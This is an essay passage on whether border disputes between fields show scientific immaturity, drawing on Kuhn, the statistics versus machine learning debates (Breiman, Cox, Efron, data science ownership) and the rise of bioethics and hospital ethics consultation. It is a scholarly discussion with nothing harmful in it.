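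There are reasons to discount some of this talk. Kusch interprets it as an adaptation to the antiscientific mood of the time, and Jaensch said at the time that much of it came from a fashionable tone of voice. Bühler also wrote that the mechanistic view of the mind common in the late nineteenth century appeared to have failed. The earlier dispute between Wundt and the Würzburg psychologists makes it doubtful that the field had a shared paradigm, although a defender of psychology's maturity might say that an old one was breaking down, as Kuhn thought happens before a revolution.

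In 1962 Kuhn called it an open question which parts of social science had acquired a paradigm at all. Psychologists were among the researchers whose endless arguments over fundamentals had struck him in 1958–59. He was reporting an impression, and he wasn't writing about Germany in particular. If anything, that strengthens the point, because most of the psychologists he met were presumably American, and Americans already had separate psychological institutes in 1913, when Wundt advised Germans against copying them. Psychologists in both countries had secured posts of their own before Kuhn wrote, and he still could not say that they had a paradigm.

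## Statistics and machine learning

The electricians and the German psychologists had no paradigm, so their cases show only how immature fields behave. The comparison also requires established sciences that have quarrelled with a neighbour, as statistics has with machine learning since about 2000. Both groups fit mathematical functions to data, but they disagree about what makes a fitted function good. Statisticians have also complained that computer scientists are winning posts, money and a new name, "data science", for work that statisticians have done for generations.

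### Whether statistics has a paradigm

The case is useful only if statistics can be called mature for reasons unrelated to its borders, and its history provides some. In 1914 the astronomer Arthur Eddington suggested that the spread of normally distributed measurements was best estimated from their average absolute deviation. R. A. Fisher answered in 1920 by proving that the root mean square deviation was better, and that no other estimator could beat it. Efron (2020) tells this story in *Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution* and writes that statisticians did not really understand estimation until Fisher's work in the 1920s.

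Fisher's successors seem to have worked much as Franklin's did. Leo Breiman returned to academic life in 1980 after thirteen years as a consultant and started reading the *Annals of Statistics*. Every article began by assuming that a particular model had generated the data, then derived estimates, tests and large-sample behaviour. Breiman (2001) complained about this in *Statistical Modeling*, but he was also giving a fair description of normal science, because the authors took their foundations for granted, wrote for colleagues and knew what counted as a result.

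Statisticians, however, spent much of the twentieth century arguing about what probability means. Frequentists interpret it as a long-run frequency, while Bayesians use it for degrees of belief, which they update as data come in. Both sides ordinarily begin with a model of how the data arose, and Breiman put them in the same camp, even though their argument looks like one over first principles. Their disagreement resembles the one between electricians who believed in one fluid and those who believed in two, except that Bayesians and frequentists can reach different conclusions from the same data. Statistics is therefore a less clear case of maturity than physics, though a much clearer one than psychology in 1913.

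### Breiman's two cultures

As a consultant to the US Environmental Protection Agency, Breiman once had to determine whether chemical compounds contained chlorine from their mass spectra, which record the fragments each compound breaks into. There were too few chemists to read all the spectra. He had 30,000 compounds of known structure and set aside 5,000 of them for testing. The usual statistical methods were hard to adapt to spectra of different lengths, so he built a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes-or-no questions. It was right about 95 per cent of the time, both for compounds with chlorine and for those without. When he described the method to a friend in the Berkeley statistics department, the friend first asked, "What's the model for the data?"

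Breiman generalised from this kind of experience in the 2001 article, subtitled *The Two Cultures*. Members of the data modelling culture choose an equation that includes random noise, estimate its parameters, and check that it fits. Members of the algorithmic modelling culture treat the process that produced the data as unknown, look for any function that predicts well, and judge it on cases they did not use to build it. Breiman guessed that 98 per cent of statisticians belonged to the data modelling culture. Most algorithmic modellers worked outside statistics, in a community of young computer scientists, physicists and engineers that had formed in the mid-1980s around neural networks and decision trees.

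Leo Breiman argued that statisticians' usual checks could not support the conclusions they drew. When he simulated data with seven predictors and a controlled amount of curvature, standard tests did not reject a straight-line model until the curvature was extreme. Many different models can also pass the same checks. Someone who wants the best equation with five predictors out of thirty has about 140,000 to choose from, and many usually have an error within 1 per cent of the lowest. Each would lead to a different conclusion about which predictors matter. He thought accuracy on new cases was a better test of how closely a model resembles nature, and that statisticians who insisted on data models had kept themselves from working on problems such as speech and image recognition.

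David Cox, whose model of survival times Breiman had called a default in medical journals, replied that the article was partly based on a caricature. He agreed, somewhat reluctantly, that a black box may be best for short-term forecasts of floods or the economy. But people often want predictions for conditions quite unlike those that produced the data, such as the future course of Britain's epidemic of variant Creutzfeldt-Jakob disease, or the effect on American cancer rates of cutting medical X-rays by 10 per cent. For such questions an analyst needs some understanding of the underlying process. Cox therefore wanted models whose parameters mean something to scientists in the field, and he did not consider fit the main reason to choose a model.

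Efron, who also replied, doubted that people compare methods fairly. New methods always look better than old ones, he wrote, partly because researchers work harder at tuning a new and exciting method. He added that complicated methods are harder to criticise than simple ones. He thought prediction was only occasionally enough, because the ultimate aim of most statistical surveys is to identify causes.

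In his rejoinder, Breiman accepted Cox's points about the epidemic and the X-rays, and agreed that surveys often aim at causes. But he added that an analyst should trust a model's account of causes more when the model predicts better. If a model predicts barely better than guessing that every patient survives, there is little reason to believe what it implies about why patients die. He and Cox also disagreed about what mainstream statistics was. Cox meant careful work on particular problems, while Breiman counted the people who run standard software packages, and estimated that they outnumbered Cox's kind of statistician by at least a hundred to one.

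The 2001 exchange was a dispute over standards. These statisticians were debating which methods were legitimate, and Kuhn did not expect to see such debates often in a mature field. But there was hardly any dispute over ownership, and none of them tried to keep the new methods out of statistics. Cox wrote that it would be "impoverished and extremely unhistorical" to exclude Breiman's kind of work. Efron remarked that there were fewer statisticians and more statistical problems than before, and that "we need all the help we can get".

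Twenty years later, Robert Kass still objected in *The Two Cultures* that Breiman had made prediction primary and explanation secondary, and so had mistaken one component of science for the whole. Causal Analysis in Theory and Practice (2020), a blog at the University of California, Los Angeles, credits Cox and Efron with noticing that Breiman left out causal questions. That is a fair reading of Efron, but Cox was more guarded. He said that the models he wanted were only "potentially causal", because a single type of study can rarely establish a cause.

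### One fit and two questions

A small example shows how two competent people can look at the same fitted equation and disagree about whether it is any good. Suppose a city measures soot and nitrogen dioxide in its air for 100 days and counts hospital admissions for breathing trouble. Traffic produces both pollutants, so their levels rise and fall together, with a correlation of 0.99. An analyst expresses each pollutant in standard deviations from its mean and fits the equation

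admissions = average + b₁ × soot + b₂ × nitrogen dioxide + noise

Suppose also that b₁ and b₂ are both really 10, and that the noise has a standard deviation of 10 admissions. The variance of the estimate of either coefficient is

variance = σ² / (n(1 − r²))

where σ is the standard deviation of the noise, n is the number of days and r is the correlation between the pollutants. If the pollutants were uncorrelated, the variance would be 100/100 = 1, and the standard error would be one admission. At a correlation of 0.99, the variance is larger by a factor of 1/(1 − 0.99²), or about 50, and the standard error is about 7. Even if the estimate happened to be exactly 10, its 95 per cent confidence interval would run from about −4 to 24. The analyst could not rule out that soot does nothing, and the same goes for nitrogen dioxide.

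Forecasts from the same equation are still accurate. If the estimate for soot is too high, the estimate for nitrogen dioxide is almost certainly too low by a similar amount, because the data determine the sum of the coefficients much more precisely than the difference. The estimated sum has variance 2σ²/(n(1 + r)) and a standard error of about 1, while the estimated difference has variance 2σ²/(n(1 − r)) and a standard error of about 14. On ordinary days both pollutants are high or both are low, so the forecast depends almost entirely on the sum. Averaged over such days, uncertainty about the coefficients adds about 2σ²/n = 2 to the noise variance of 100, the same as if the pollutants were uncorrelated. This raises the typical forecasting error from 10 admissions to about 10.1.

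A hospital manager can use this equation to decide how many beds to keep free tomorrow, but a mayor who can afford to clean up only one pollutant can't use it to choose which, because she needs to know b₁ and b₂ separately. Testing the equation on another 100 ordinary days would reassure the manager but wouldn't help the mayor. The analyst would need about 5,000 days of data, or nearly fourteen years, to bring the standard errors down to 1, unless something made the two pollutants vary separately. Even precise coefficients would not measure the benefit of cleaner air if, for example, cold weather increased both traffic and illness.

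Estimating a parameter with its uncertainty is therefore a different task from minimising expected error on new data. The mayor's question also resembles Cox's question about X-rays, because she wants to change one thing while leaving the rest alone, and the data contain almost no days when that happened.

### Whether accuracy on new cases is enough

Breiman's main medical example used data on 155 hepatitis patients, 32 of whom died, with 19 measurements on each. Two of the measurements were highly correlated. An earlier analyst had concluded that four of the 19 were important. In 1983 Persi Diaconis and Efron tested this by drawing 500 bootstrap samples (random samples of the same patients, drawn with replacement) and selecting the important measurements again in each one. None of the original four was selected in more than 60 per cent of the samples, so they advised readers not to take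 the list too seriously.

Breiman analysed the same data with random forests, a method he had recently developed. A random forest consists of many decision trees, each built from its own bootstrap sample with some randomness in the choice of questions, and the trees vote on each case. The forest's error rate was 12.3 per cent, against 17.4 per cent for logistic regression, the standard statistical method, and 20.6 per cent for guessing that everyone lives. Measurements 12 and 17 stood out. A forest using either one alone had an error rate of 14.3 per cent, and using both was no better. Either could replace the other, so when one appeared important in a bootstrap sample, the other did not, which explained why neither had been chosen consistently. Breiman concluded that more accurate prediction is associated with more reliable information about the underlying process.

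The result supports part of that conclusion. Breiman used the better predictor to find something that the earlier analysts had missed. But he could not say whether measurement 12 or measurement 17 contributed to patients' deaths, which a doctor deciding what to treat would want to know. Efron asked in what sense either measurement was "important". Breiman, whose own definition of importance was based on prediction, admitted that the question had puzzled him on and off for a long time and that nobody had a satisfactory theoretical definition.

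By 2020, Efron thought that Breiman had been "more prescient than me" about how successful the prediction algorithms would be. But he still distinguished prediction from estimation and from attribution, the task of deciding which predictors matter. He suspected that prediction was easier. Even an inefficient method can predict very well. For example, when the centre of a normal distribution is estimated from 25 observations, the median's expected squared error is 57 per cent larger than the mean's. When the two are used to predict the next observation, the median's error is only 2 per cent larger, because most of the error comes from that observation and neither method can reduce it.

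He also showed that a model may predict accurately without revealing much about causes. In a study of 102 men, 52 with prostate cancer and 50 without, researchers had measured the activity of 6,033 genes. Efron trained a random forest on half the men, and it misclassified only one of the other 51. He then deleted all 348 genes that the forest had used and trained a new one, which made no errors. After he had deleted the 364 genes used by the second forest, a third made one error. Apparently, many genes were weakly associated with the disease and could replace one another as predictors, so the first forest's accuracy did not show which ones a biologist should study.

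Efron also raised a concern that applies even to someone who wants only predictions. He had split the men into training and test groups at random, as people in machine learning recommend. When he instead trained the forest on the men with the lowest identity numbers and tested it on the 51 with the highest, it got 12 wrong, and the error rate rose from 2 per cent to 24. He guessed that the researchers had enrolled the men in that order and that their methods had changed slightly over time. A random split hides such changes because it mixes early cases with late ones. He said he would hesitate to recommend the original rule to a friend worried about prostate cancer.

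Traditional methods can suffer from the same problem. A logistic regression for predicting deaths among sick newborns had an error rate of 20 per cent on the first year's data and 22 per cent on the second year's. Efron conjectured that prediction algorithms are more vulnerable because they rely on many weak associations that may not last. In *Discussion of “Prediction, Estimation, and Attribution” by Bradley Efron*, Friedman, Hastie and Tibshirani (2020) saw "more of a continuum" between the old methods and the new than he did.

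The examples of the hospital manager and the mayor suggest that much of this dispute could be settled if people said whether they want to forecast similar cases or to learn what would happen if they changed something. They would still disagree about priorities, meaning which of these two goals statisticians should mostly pursue, and about the empirical question of how often an accurate predictor is also a good guide to causes.

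### Who owns data science

Statisticians began to complain loudly about ownership more than a decade after Breiman's article. In Amstat News' *Aren't We Data Science?* (2013), Marie Davidian, president of the American Statistical Association, described learning by chance of a new National Consortium for Data Science in North Carolina, of which her own university was a founding member. None of the 17 member representatives it listed was a statistician. Only two of the about 80 people invited to its first summit worked for an organisation with "statistics" in its name. Colleagues elsewhere told her that some university administrators thought statistics was relevant only to small data sets.

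Davidian ended by saying, "We aren't data science, but we have a critical role to play." Some readers thought she had conceded too much. One commented that computer scientists were trying to take over machine learning and predictive modelling, and that people in the field did not want the association to give them up. The magazine later printed *We Are Data Science*, which supported her call to arms and urged statisticians to practise every type of data analysis. In 2014 Bin Yu, then president of the Institute of Mathematical Statistics, called her presidential address "Let us own data science".

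The ASA made a more modest claim in a formal statement in 2015, which named three professional communities as foundational to data science: database management, statistics and machine learning, and distributed and parallel computing. Statisticians were thus claiming a share of the work alongside machine-learning researchers, while accepting that computer scientists had a share too.

In a September 2015 lecture, later published as *50 Years of Data Science*, the statistician David Donoho discussed a new initiative at the University of Michigan, which was about to spend $100 million on data science and hire 35 academics. He pointed out that Michigan had a large and respected statistics department, but the initiative's leaders came from electrical engineering and medicine. Only one of the more than 20 speakers at the opening symposium was from statistics. Donoho reported that many academic statisticians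 saw such programmes as "cultural appropriation".

Michigan staff told Donoho that this impression was misleading, because statisticians had helped to plan the initiative and were one of the two largest groups taking part. Donoho replied that this was his point, since the university was relying on statistics without advertising it. The correction shows that statisticians had a larger share in the work than the publicity suggested, so the dispute at Michigan was largely about the name and who led the initiative.

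The complaint was also an old one. In *Trilobites and Us*, Speed found the themes of a 2013 workshop on the future of statistics familiar. Speakers praised the work statisticians were doing, then warned that others would take it over unless statisticians changed their ways. The only difference was that the others were now data scientists, where before they had been computer scientists, machine learners or data miners. The worry was still present in 2017, when Louise Ryan gave an invited talk called "But I'm a Data Scientist Too, Aren't I?", according to ENAR's *Keynote Speakers* (2017), the programme of a biostatistics meeting.

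The dispute over who controls data science is separate from the one between Cox and Breiman. A university could settle most of the first by putting statisticians in charge of its data science programme, but that would not have resolved Cox and Breiman's disagreement about the X-rays. Even if every statistician had adopted Breiman's view, someone would still have had to decide who got the 35 posts. The disputes are connected, however. Breiman had warned that statisticians who defined their field by familiar tools and problems would miss new opportunities. Donoho traces similar warnings back to 1962, when John Tukey argued that data analysis was a science of its own and that formal statistical theory was only one part of it. Most academic departments took little notice before 2000. Others then took up work that statisticians had judged uninteresting or unsound, so they controlled it when it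 became valuable.

Statisticians argued about standards first and about jobs later. Kusch found a different sequence in Germany, where competition for professorships seems to have intensified the argument about logic. In both cases, people fought hardest over ownership when posts and funds were available, which doesn't depend on whether either side has a paradigm.

### What the two fields share

Statistics and machine learning fit Kuhn's remark that communities working on the same problems share several major paradigms. Machine-learning theorists reason about error with the same probability theory that statisticians use, and usually assume that cases are independent draws from a single distribution. Researchers in both fields judge a prediction rule by cross-validation, repeatedly fitting it to part of the data and testing it on the rest. Breiman credited statisticians, including Tukey, with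 recommending the method in the 1970s, and regretted that their colleagues in statistics had used it so little.

Statisticians and machine learning researchers have adopted each other's methods. Efron, a statistician, invented the bootstrap, and Breiman used it to build random forests, which machine learning researchers then adopted. The two groups also share textbooks. One by Efron and Trevor Hastie starts with Bayesian and frequentist inference and goes on to random forests and neural networks. In Kuhn's account, students acquire a paradigm largely from textbooks and the problems in them. A common textbook is therefore a sign that the two groups share at least part of a paradigm, and the German philosophers and psychologists had nothing comparable.

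### Alchemy

A defender of the argument from borders can reply that machine learning is also an immature field, so Kuhn would lead us to expect a dispute between it and statistics. The best-known support for this comes from Ali Rahimi, a machine learning researcher at Google, who said in December 2017 that the field had become alchemy. He was accepting an award at NIPS, the field's leading conference, for a paper he and Benjamin Recht had written ten years earlier.

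Rahimi accepted that methods can work without rigorous knowledge behind them. Alchemists, he said, had helped to invent metallurgy and ways of dyeing cloth and making glass, though they also believed they could turn base metals into gold. He had no objection to using such methods for a photo-sharing service, but engineers were starting to use machine learning in health care and in systems that shape public debate, where he wanted methods based on rigorous knowledge. One of his examples was batch normalisation, a widely used technique for training neural networks faster. The usual explanation was that it reduces "internal covariate shift". Rahimi complained that researchers repeated this without a theorem or experiment to show why it should help, or a clear account of what the phrase meant. He asked for simple experiments that would isolate why a method works.

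Yann LeCun, who then directed AI research at Facebook, answered that the comparison was insulting and, more importantly, wrong. Engineers have often built things before anyone could explain them, such as telescopes before a theory of optics and steam engines before thermodynamics. He thought it dangerous to criticise a whole community because its theory had not caught up with its practice. That attitude, he said, had led researchers to abandon neural networks for more than ten years, despite ample evidence that they worked.

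Rahimi and LeCun agreed that the methods worked and that the theory lagged behind. That lag does not make machine learning preparadigmatic, because researchers can follow a paradigm without agreeing on why it works. A better test is whether people in the field agree on what counts as solving a problem.

Donoho attributes machine learning's success mainly to what the linguist Mark Liberman called the Common Task Framework. Organisers publish a set of training data, competitors submit prediction rules, and a referee automatically scores each rule on data the competitors have never seen. Researchers can see at once whether a new method is better than the last, without arguing about foundations. According to Liberman, error rates on such tasks fall by a fixed percentage each year until they level off, and most progress comes from many small improvements. This is a lot like Kuhn's normal science,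 in which able people can count on making progress with well-defined puzzles.

However, the framework became established partly because a funding agency wanted it. In the 1960s John Pierce, an engineer at Bell Laboratories, judged that machine translation research was prone to "glamor and deceit", and he helped bring American work on it almost to a halt for decades. By the late 1980s, researchers at IBM were making definite progress using Canadian parliamentary records in English and French, and the US defence research agency DARPA adopted the framework for translation research. Kuhn expected a community to draw its standards from an achievement that its own members admired. The IBM group had such an achievement, but a government agency helped make it a standard for other researchers.

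Efron adds that there is still no theory of optimal prediction to compare with Fisher's theory of estimation. The leading algorithms work in completely different ways, and neural networks, support vector machines, boosting and random forests have each been prominent in turn, followed by neural networks again. He thought researchers in 2020 understood prediction about as well as statisticians had understood estimation before the 1920s. If he is right, machine learning lacked the kind of theory that statistics had. But researchers did not split into lasting schools that rejected one another's evidence, as the early electricians had. When neural networks won competitions, people who had worked on other methods adopted them. Machine learning in these years is best described as a field with firm agreement on what counts as success and little on why its methods succeed, and Kuhn's scheme has no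 obvious place for that combination.

### A revolution in statistics

A Kuhnian might instead call the quarrel a revolution, since Kuhn expected debates about standards to return when a paradigm is under attack. Breiman gives this reading some support, because he thought statisticians were building increasingly complicated data models because they were stuck, and Kuhn saw a profusion of elaborate versions of a theory as a sign of crisis. Efron's change of mind between 2001 and 2020 could pass for a partial conversion.

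The outcome fits less well. After a revolution, most members of a field should give up the old paradigm, but few statisticians have given up estimating parameters. Efron describes a genetic study of 15,358 people in which researchers tested about a million variants, one at a time, for association with narrow blood vessels in the eye. They used ordinary linear regression and corrected for the number of tests. They wanted to know which variants mattered, which a black box that predicted narrowing would not have shown. Efron says that statistics split in about 2000 into a branch devoted to pure prediction and a branch that kept to mathematical models, and that there have since been some attempts to reunite them. This looks more like specialties dividing up a field, as Kuhn describes in his late essays, than like one paradigm replacing another.

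Even if the dispute between statistics and machine learning was part of a revolution, that would not support the argument that border disputes show a science is immature. Only a field that already has a paradigm can have a revolution, so the dispute would be a sign that statistics was mature and under strain. Someone who saw only the dispute could not distinguish it from the quarrels of a field that had not yet found its first paradigm.

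If statistics is mature, this case counts against the argument as the first section stated it, even if machine learning is immature. Statisticians had a paradigm and still spent years disputing who owned data science. The case therefore raises our estimate of how likely such disputes are in a mature science, which is the denominator of the likelihood ratio.

A weaker version of the argument would survive. Perhaps a lasting border dispute shows that at least one of the parties is immature, without showing which. In AI safety, the immature party might be machine learning, AI ethics or some other claimant, so the dispute would not count against alignment research in particular. The quarrel between statisticians and machine-learning researchers cannot refute this version while the maturity of machine learning remains in doubt. Refuting it would require a lasting dispute between two plainly mature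 fields.

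## Bioethics and clinical medicine

Medical researchers already had reliable methods and a long record of success when American physicians lost sole control of some of their most important decisions. Until the 1960s, a physician normally decided alone, or with colleagues, whether to keep a dying patient alive and whether to use a patient in an experiment. Lawyers, theologians, philosophers and officials then claimed a part in these decisions, and some of them founded bioethics, the study of moral questions in medicine and biology. People have argued ever since about who is qualified to answer such questions. The dispute could be a counterexample to the argument from borders, because one side was an established science.

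### How outsiders came to share the decisions

In *Strangers at the Bedside*, the historian David Rothman (2003) writes that bedside decisions were almost exclusively the physician's concern until well after the Second World War, even when they raised basic ethical and social questions. He dates the start of the critical decade of change to 1966, when Henry Beecher, an anaesthetist at Harvard, published an exposé of 22 medical studies in which researchers had put people at risk, often without telling them. Physicians had injected live cancer cells into elderly hospital patients, and others had deliberately infected children with hepatitis at Willowbrook, a New York institution for children with intellectual disabilities. According to a Los Angeles Times review of the book (1991), Rothman traced the attitudes behind such research to the war, when people expected everyone to make sacrifices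 for the common good.

Beecher trusted the conscience of a good investigator more than he trusted rules. Congress instead passed a law in 1974 requiring committee review of federally funded research on human subjects.

Physicians themselves asked outsiders to decide who should receive dialysis. In 1960 Belding Scribner in Seattle devised a tube that let doctors connect a patient to an artificial kidney repeatedly, so that people with failed kidneys could live for years. The Seattle centre had room for only a few of them. Its physicians ruled out patients who were medically unsuitable, and a committee of seven people, most of them not doctors, chose among the rest. *Life* magazine reported in 1962 that the members considered such things as a candidate's income, number of dependants and church attendance. The selection largely ended after Congress agreed in 1972 to pay for dialysis for almost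 everyone who needed it, although nobody had found the right principle for choosing patients.

Other physicians resisted. In 1968 Senator Walter Mondale held hearings on whether the public should have some oversight of medical advances such as heart transplants. The surgeon Owen Wangensteen told him that if he was thinking of theologians, lawyers and philosophers, "I cannot see how they could help" (Center for Bioethics and Culture, 2005).

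The last case in Rothman's decade began in 1975, when Karen Ann Quinlan, aged 21, stopped breathing and suffered severe brain damage. Her doctors refused her parents' request to disconnect the ventilator. In 1976 the New Jersey Supreme Court ruled that doctors could disconnect it without legal liability if her family and physicians agreed that she had no reasonable chance of regaining consciousness and a hospital ethics committee concurred. The judges wanted to limit doctors' authority, but they were unsure what an ethics committee could add, and they gave it the medical task of confirming a prognosis.

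### Callahan's missing discipline

Bioethicists were also unsure who was qualified to make ethical decisions in medicine. Daniel Callahan, a philosopher who helped found the Hastings Center, a bioethics research institute, discussed the problem in his 1973 essay "Bioethics as a Discipline", later translated into Portuguese as *A bioética como disciplina* (Callahan, 2017). He and some colleagues had spent months persuading a group of physicians that medical training did not necessarily qualify them to make good ethical decisions. The physicians eventually agreed, then brought him a harrowing case and demanded a quick yes or no. When he mumbled that he was not really qualified to tell them what to do, they asked who was.

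Callahan wrote that bioethics was not yet a full discipline. It lacked general acceptance, disciplinary standards, criteria of excellence and clear norms for teaching, and most of its practitioners had come from other fields and were inventing it as they worked. This sounds like Kuhn's account of optics before Newton, but Callahan thought the lack of tradition gave bioethicists a rare opportunity. He set them three tasks: to identify which problems raise moral questions, to provide systematic ways of thinking about them, and to help scientists and physicians reach the right decision by the time one was needed.

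Callahan also predicted that scientists would complain that the bioethicist was not a trained scientist, physicians that he had never treated patients, sociologists that his anecdotes were worthless, and philosophers that he was neglecting solid philosophical work. Callahan's reply was, in effect, "so what?" He thought an important test of the field would be whether physicians and scientists called on it.

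In *Strategic Ambiguity*, Schütz (2023) interprets the word "discipline" in the title of Callahan's essay as a strategy for gaining professional and political legitimacy. The Library of Congress cited Callahan when it added "bioethics" to its catalogue in 1974. But he later said of bioethics, "It's not a discipline", and declined to call himself a bioethicist. If Schütz is right, the essay was partly boundary-work, and its title is poor evidence that a discipline existed.

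### Abbott on how professions divide work

The sociologist Andrew Abbott gave a general account of such contests in *The System of Professions* (1988). Earlier sociologists had mostly studied how a single occupation acquired its schools, associations and licences. Abbott focused on the work professions do and how they compete for it. One profession usually gains a task at another's expense, so he thought it a mistake to study any profession alone.

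Abbott uses "jurisdiction" to mean the link between a profession and its work. To claim a task, members of a profession have to show that they can diagnose a problem, reason from the diagnosis when the answer is not obvious, and treat the problem. They also need abstract knowledge, which lets them extend their methods to new problems and redescribe other professions' problems as their own. In the nineteenth century, for example, unhappy Americans often took their troubles to a clergyman. Neurologists redescribed many of these troubles as disorders of the nerves, and psychiatrists later explained them with theories of the mind. The clergy had no comparable theory of everyday unhappiness, and many of them later learned psychotherapy.

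A profession can claim a task in the workplace, before the public and in law. In the workplace, people settle from day to day who does what, and the official boundaries blur because colleagues learn one another's skills. Before the public, a profession seeks recognition as the natural group to consult. In law, it seeks formal rights, such as a licence that keeps others from doing the work or a rule that only its members can be paid for it. Legal settlements are the most precise and the slowest to change, so a task may legally belong to one profession even though others have been doing it for years.

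A contest between professions can end in several ways besides full control by one of them. One profession may work under another's orders, as nurses have traditionally worked under physicians. Two may divide a task into interdependent parts, or serve different kinds of client. One may keep control of the theory while others practise, as psychiatrists did for a time with psychotherapy. The weakest claim is to an advisory role, in which one profession may interpret or comment on another's work but cannot make the decisions. Abbott thought such a role was often unstable, either the start of a profession's advance or what it had left after a defeat.

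Abbott's theory offers an explanation of ownership disputes that doesn't depend on immature science. New technology creates tasks that nobody yet owns, and professions compete for them. Ventilators and dialysis machines created such tasks in hospitals. Physicians had these machines only because medical research was succeeding, so the success of their science helped cause the dispute. The state of knowledge still matters somewhat in Abbott's theory, because a profession with weak theories or doubtful results is easier to displace, but outsiders in the 1960s did not accuse physicians of failing to understand kidneys.

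### Evans on the bioethics profession

John Evans (2012) applies this kind of analysis to bioethics in *The history and future of bioethics*. He begins with a struggle over jurisdiction between scientists and theologians. Theologians dominated the debates at first, then retreated, and professional bioethicists took their place. Evans attributes the change to the slow and subtle involvement of government, which became the main consumer of bioethical arguments. In Abbott's terms, government was a new audience that preferred a different kind of argument.

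Evans had described that kind of argument in an earlier book on human genetic engineering. Theologians debated which ends people should pursue, whereas bioethicists asked which means best served a few ends they took as given: autonomy, beneficence, non-maleficence (avoiding harm) and justice. Officials who had to justify policies to citizens of many faiths could use these four principles without choosing a theology. According to Metapsychology's review of *Playing God?*, Evans believed that the new profession had failed to challenge scientists' jurisdiction over genetic engineering or to address the fundamental questions. Callahan had a similar complaint and, according to Schütz, called this reliance on principles the "main reductionist agent" of bioethical thinking.

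Bioethicists now work in hospitals, in institutions that do research on human subjects, and as advisers to government. By 2012 Evans saw a crisis in the advisory work, because policy-makers had become less inclined to take bioethicists' advice and many observers described the debates as partisan politics. He thought the crisis might spread to hospitals and research institutions, and proposed that bioethicists give up some of their work and concentrate on their strengths.

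In *Clinical ethicists*, William Winslade disputed Evans's claim that bioethics is a distinct profession with a system of abstract knowledge. He argued that ethicists in hospitals are consultants, not professionals. They use several ethical perspectives and other skills to help people resolve conflicts, and the four principles alone would not be enough. In Abbott's theory, a group without its own abstract system has little with which to defend a task against rivals. The surveys of hospital practice favour Winslade's account.

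### Who gives ethics advice in hospitals

In ethics consultation, an individual, a small team or a committee advises on a moral problem in a patient's care. For example, a family may want to continue treatment that the doctors consider futile, or nobody may know who should speak for an unconscious patient. About 1 per cent of US hospitals had an ethics committee in 1983, according to *Health Care Ethics Consultation in the United States* (2016). In 1992 the Joint Commission, which accredits most American hospitals, required them to have a way to address ethical concerns. According to *American Medical News* (2008), that requirement firmly established the committees' role.

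Ellen Fox, a physician, led the first national survey of ethics consultation, which collected data in 1999–2000 and was published in 2007. She and her colleagues drew a random sample of 600 general hospitals, oversampled large ones because they were likely to do more consultations, and weighted the answers to represent the whole country. They questioned the "best informant" in each hospital, the person most involved in ethics consultation, and 87.4 per cent of hospitals responded. Fox, Danis and colleagues (2021), in *Ethics Consultation in U.S. Hospitals*, repeated the design with a new sample of 600. They collected data from March 2017 to September 2018, and 462 hospitals (77.1 per cent) took part.

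| | First survey (2000) | Follow-up (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| Hospitals with an ethics consultation service | 81% | 86% |
| Median case consultations per service in a year | 3 | 3 |
| Estimated case consultations nationwide in a year | 35,000 | 68,000 |
| Estimated number of people doing them | 29,000 | 27,000 |
| Physicians, as a share of these people | 34% | 24% |
| Nurses, as a share of these people | 31% | 23% |
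| Share with a fellowship or graduate degree in bioethics | 5% | 8% |
| Share who learned without formal supervision | 45% | 41% |
| Hospitals that formally evaluate their service | 28% | 19% |

Neither change in training was statistically significant. The answers also depended on one person's memory at each hospital, so the small differences deserve little weight.

In 2018 more than half of the people doing ethics consultations in hospitals were physicians, nurses or other health-care providers. Philosophers made up 2.8 per cent, and those described as ethicists or bioethicists 2.0 per cent. Physicians with a degree in bioethics were presumably counted as physicians, but only 8 per cent of all consultants had such training. Outsiders persuaded hospitals that they needed ethics advice, but the hospitals' own staff then provided most of it.

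The results differ greatly by hospital size. Services in hospitals with at least 500 beds handled a median of 32 cases in 2018, up from 15, while those in hospitals with fewer than 100 beds handled one. Individual consultants, who are probably the closest thing to a specialist profession, handled 46 per cent of cases in major teaching hospitals but only 19 per cent in non-teaching ones. Perhaps the work has been divided by workplace, with specialists taking on more of it in large academic hospitals and staff committees continuing to do it elsewhere. Bioethicists have passed Callahan's test of whether physicians call on the field in large hospitals, but have barely begun to do so in small ones.

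Physicians have lost some control over who can ask for advice. In 2018 every service allowed anyone involved in a case to request a consultation. The share of services that required the attending physician's permission fell from 9 per cent in 2000 to 2.4 per cent in 2018, and the share that had to notify the physician fell from 76 to 55 per cent. Patients lost more than physicians did, since the share that had to notify the patient or the patient's representative fell from 59 to 25 per cent. Junior staff may feel less free to ask for help than the formal rules allow. According to the abstract of *Does fear of retaliation deter requests for ethics consultation?*, a survey of nurses and social workers, fear of retaliation was common, but those who feared it did not make significantly fewer requests. The estimate was too imprecise to rule out a large effect.

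Ethics consultants usually have only an advisory role. In 2018 they recommended a single best course of action in 46 per cent of cases and described a range of acceptable ones in 50 per cent. In most places physicians, patients and families can ignore the advice, but a 1999 Texas law gave hospital ethics committees a formal part in decisions to stop life-sustaining treatment against a family's wishes.

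### Certification and its critics

The first survey alarmed many bioethicists. *Strategies to Improve Health Care Ethics Consultation* (Fox, 2016) reports concerns that ethics consultation services had little oversight and that poor advice might harm patients. Bioethics Today's *AJOB article at center of focus on hospital ethics consultation* quotes Howard Brody, who directed a medical humanities institute in Texas, as saying that if ethics committees were a drug, "they would not be approved".

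The American Society for Bioethics and Humanities (ASBH), the field's main professional association in the United States, responded with a list of core competencies, a code of ethics and a trial in which reviewers assessed portfolios of a consultant's work. It then set up a certification programme, which requires a bachelor's degree, 400 hours of recent experience in health-care ethics and a pass in a multiple-choice examination. ASBH held the first examination in late 2018, just after Fox and her colleagues finished collecting data for their follow-up survey, so the survey cannot show whether certification has improved anything.

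Some philosophers objected that there was no expertise to certify. *Being Sensible About Ethics Expertise* (2016) sets out their argument that we do not know which ethical theories are correct, and that ethical expertise is impossible without that knowledge. Tristram Engelhardt, a physician and philosopher, supported the first premise by arguing that every ethical theory assumes what it is supposed to prove.

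The second premise is the weaker one. Doctors prescribed aspirin successfully for decades before anyone knew how it worked. Similarly, an ethics consultant who knows the law on consent and can tell when two relatives are talking past each other may be useful without a correct theory of ethics. But this is a rather modest kind of expertise, since someone can be an expert on the arguments about ending treatment without being an expert on whether to end it. Iltis and Sheehan (2016) point out in *Expertise, Ethics Expertise, and Clinical Ethics Consultation* that supporters and sceptics use the term "ethics expertise" in competing ways.

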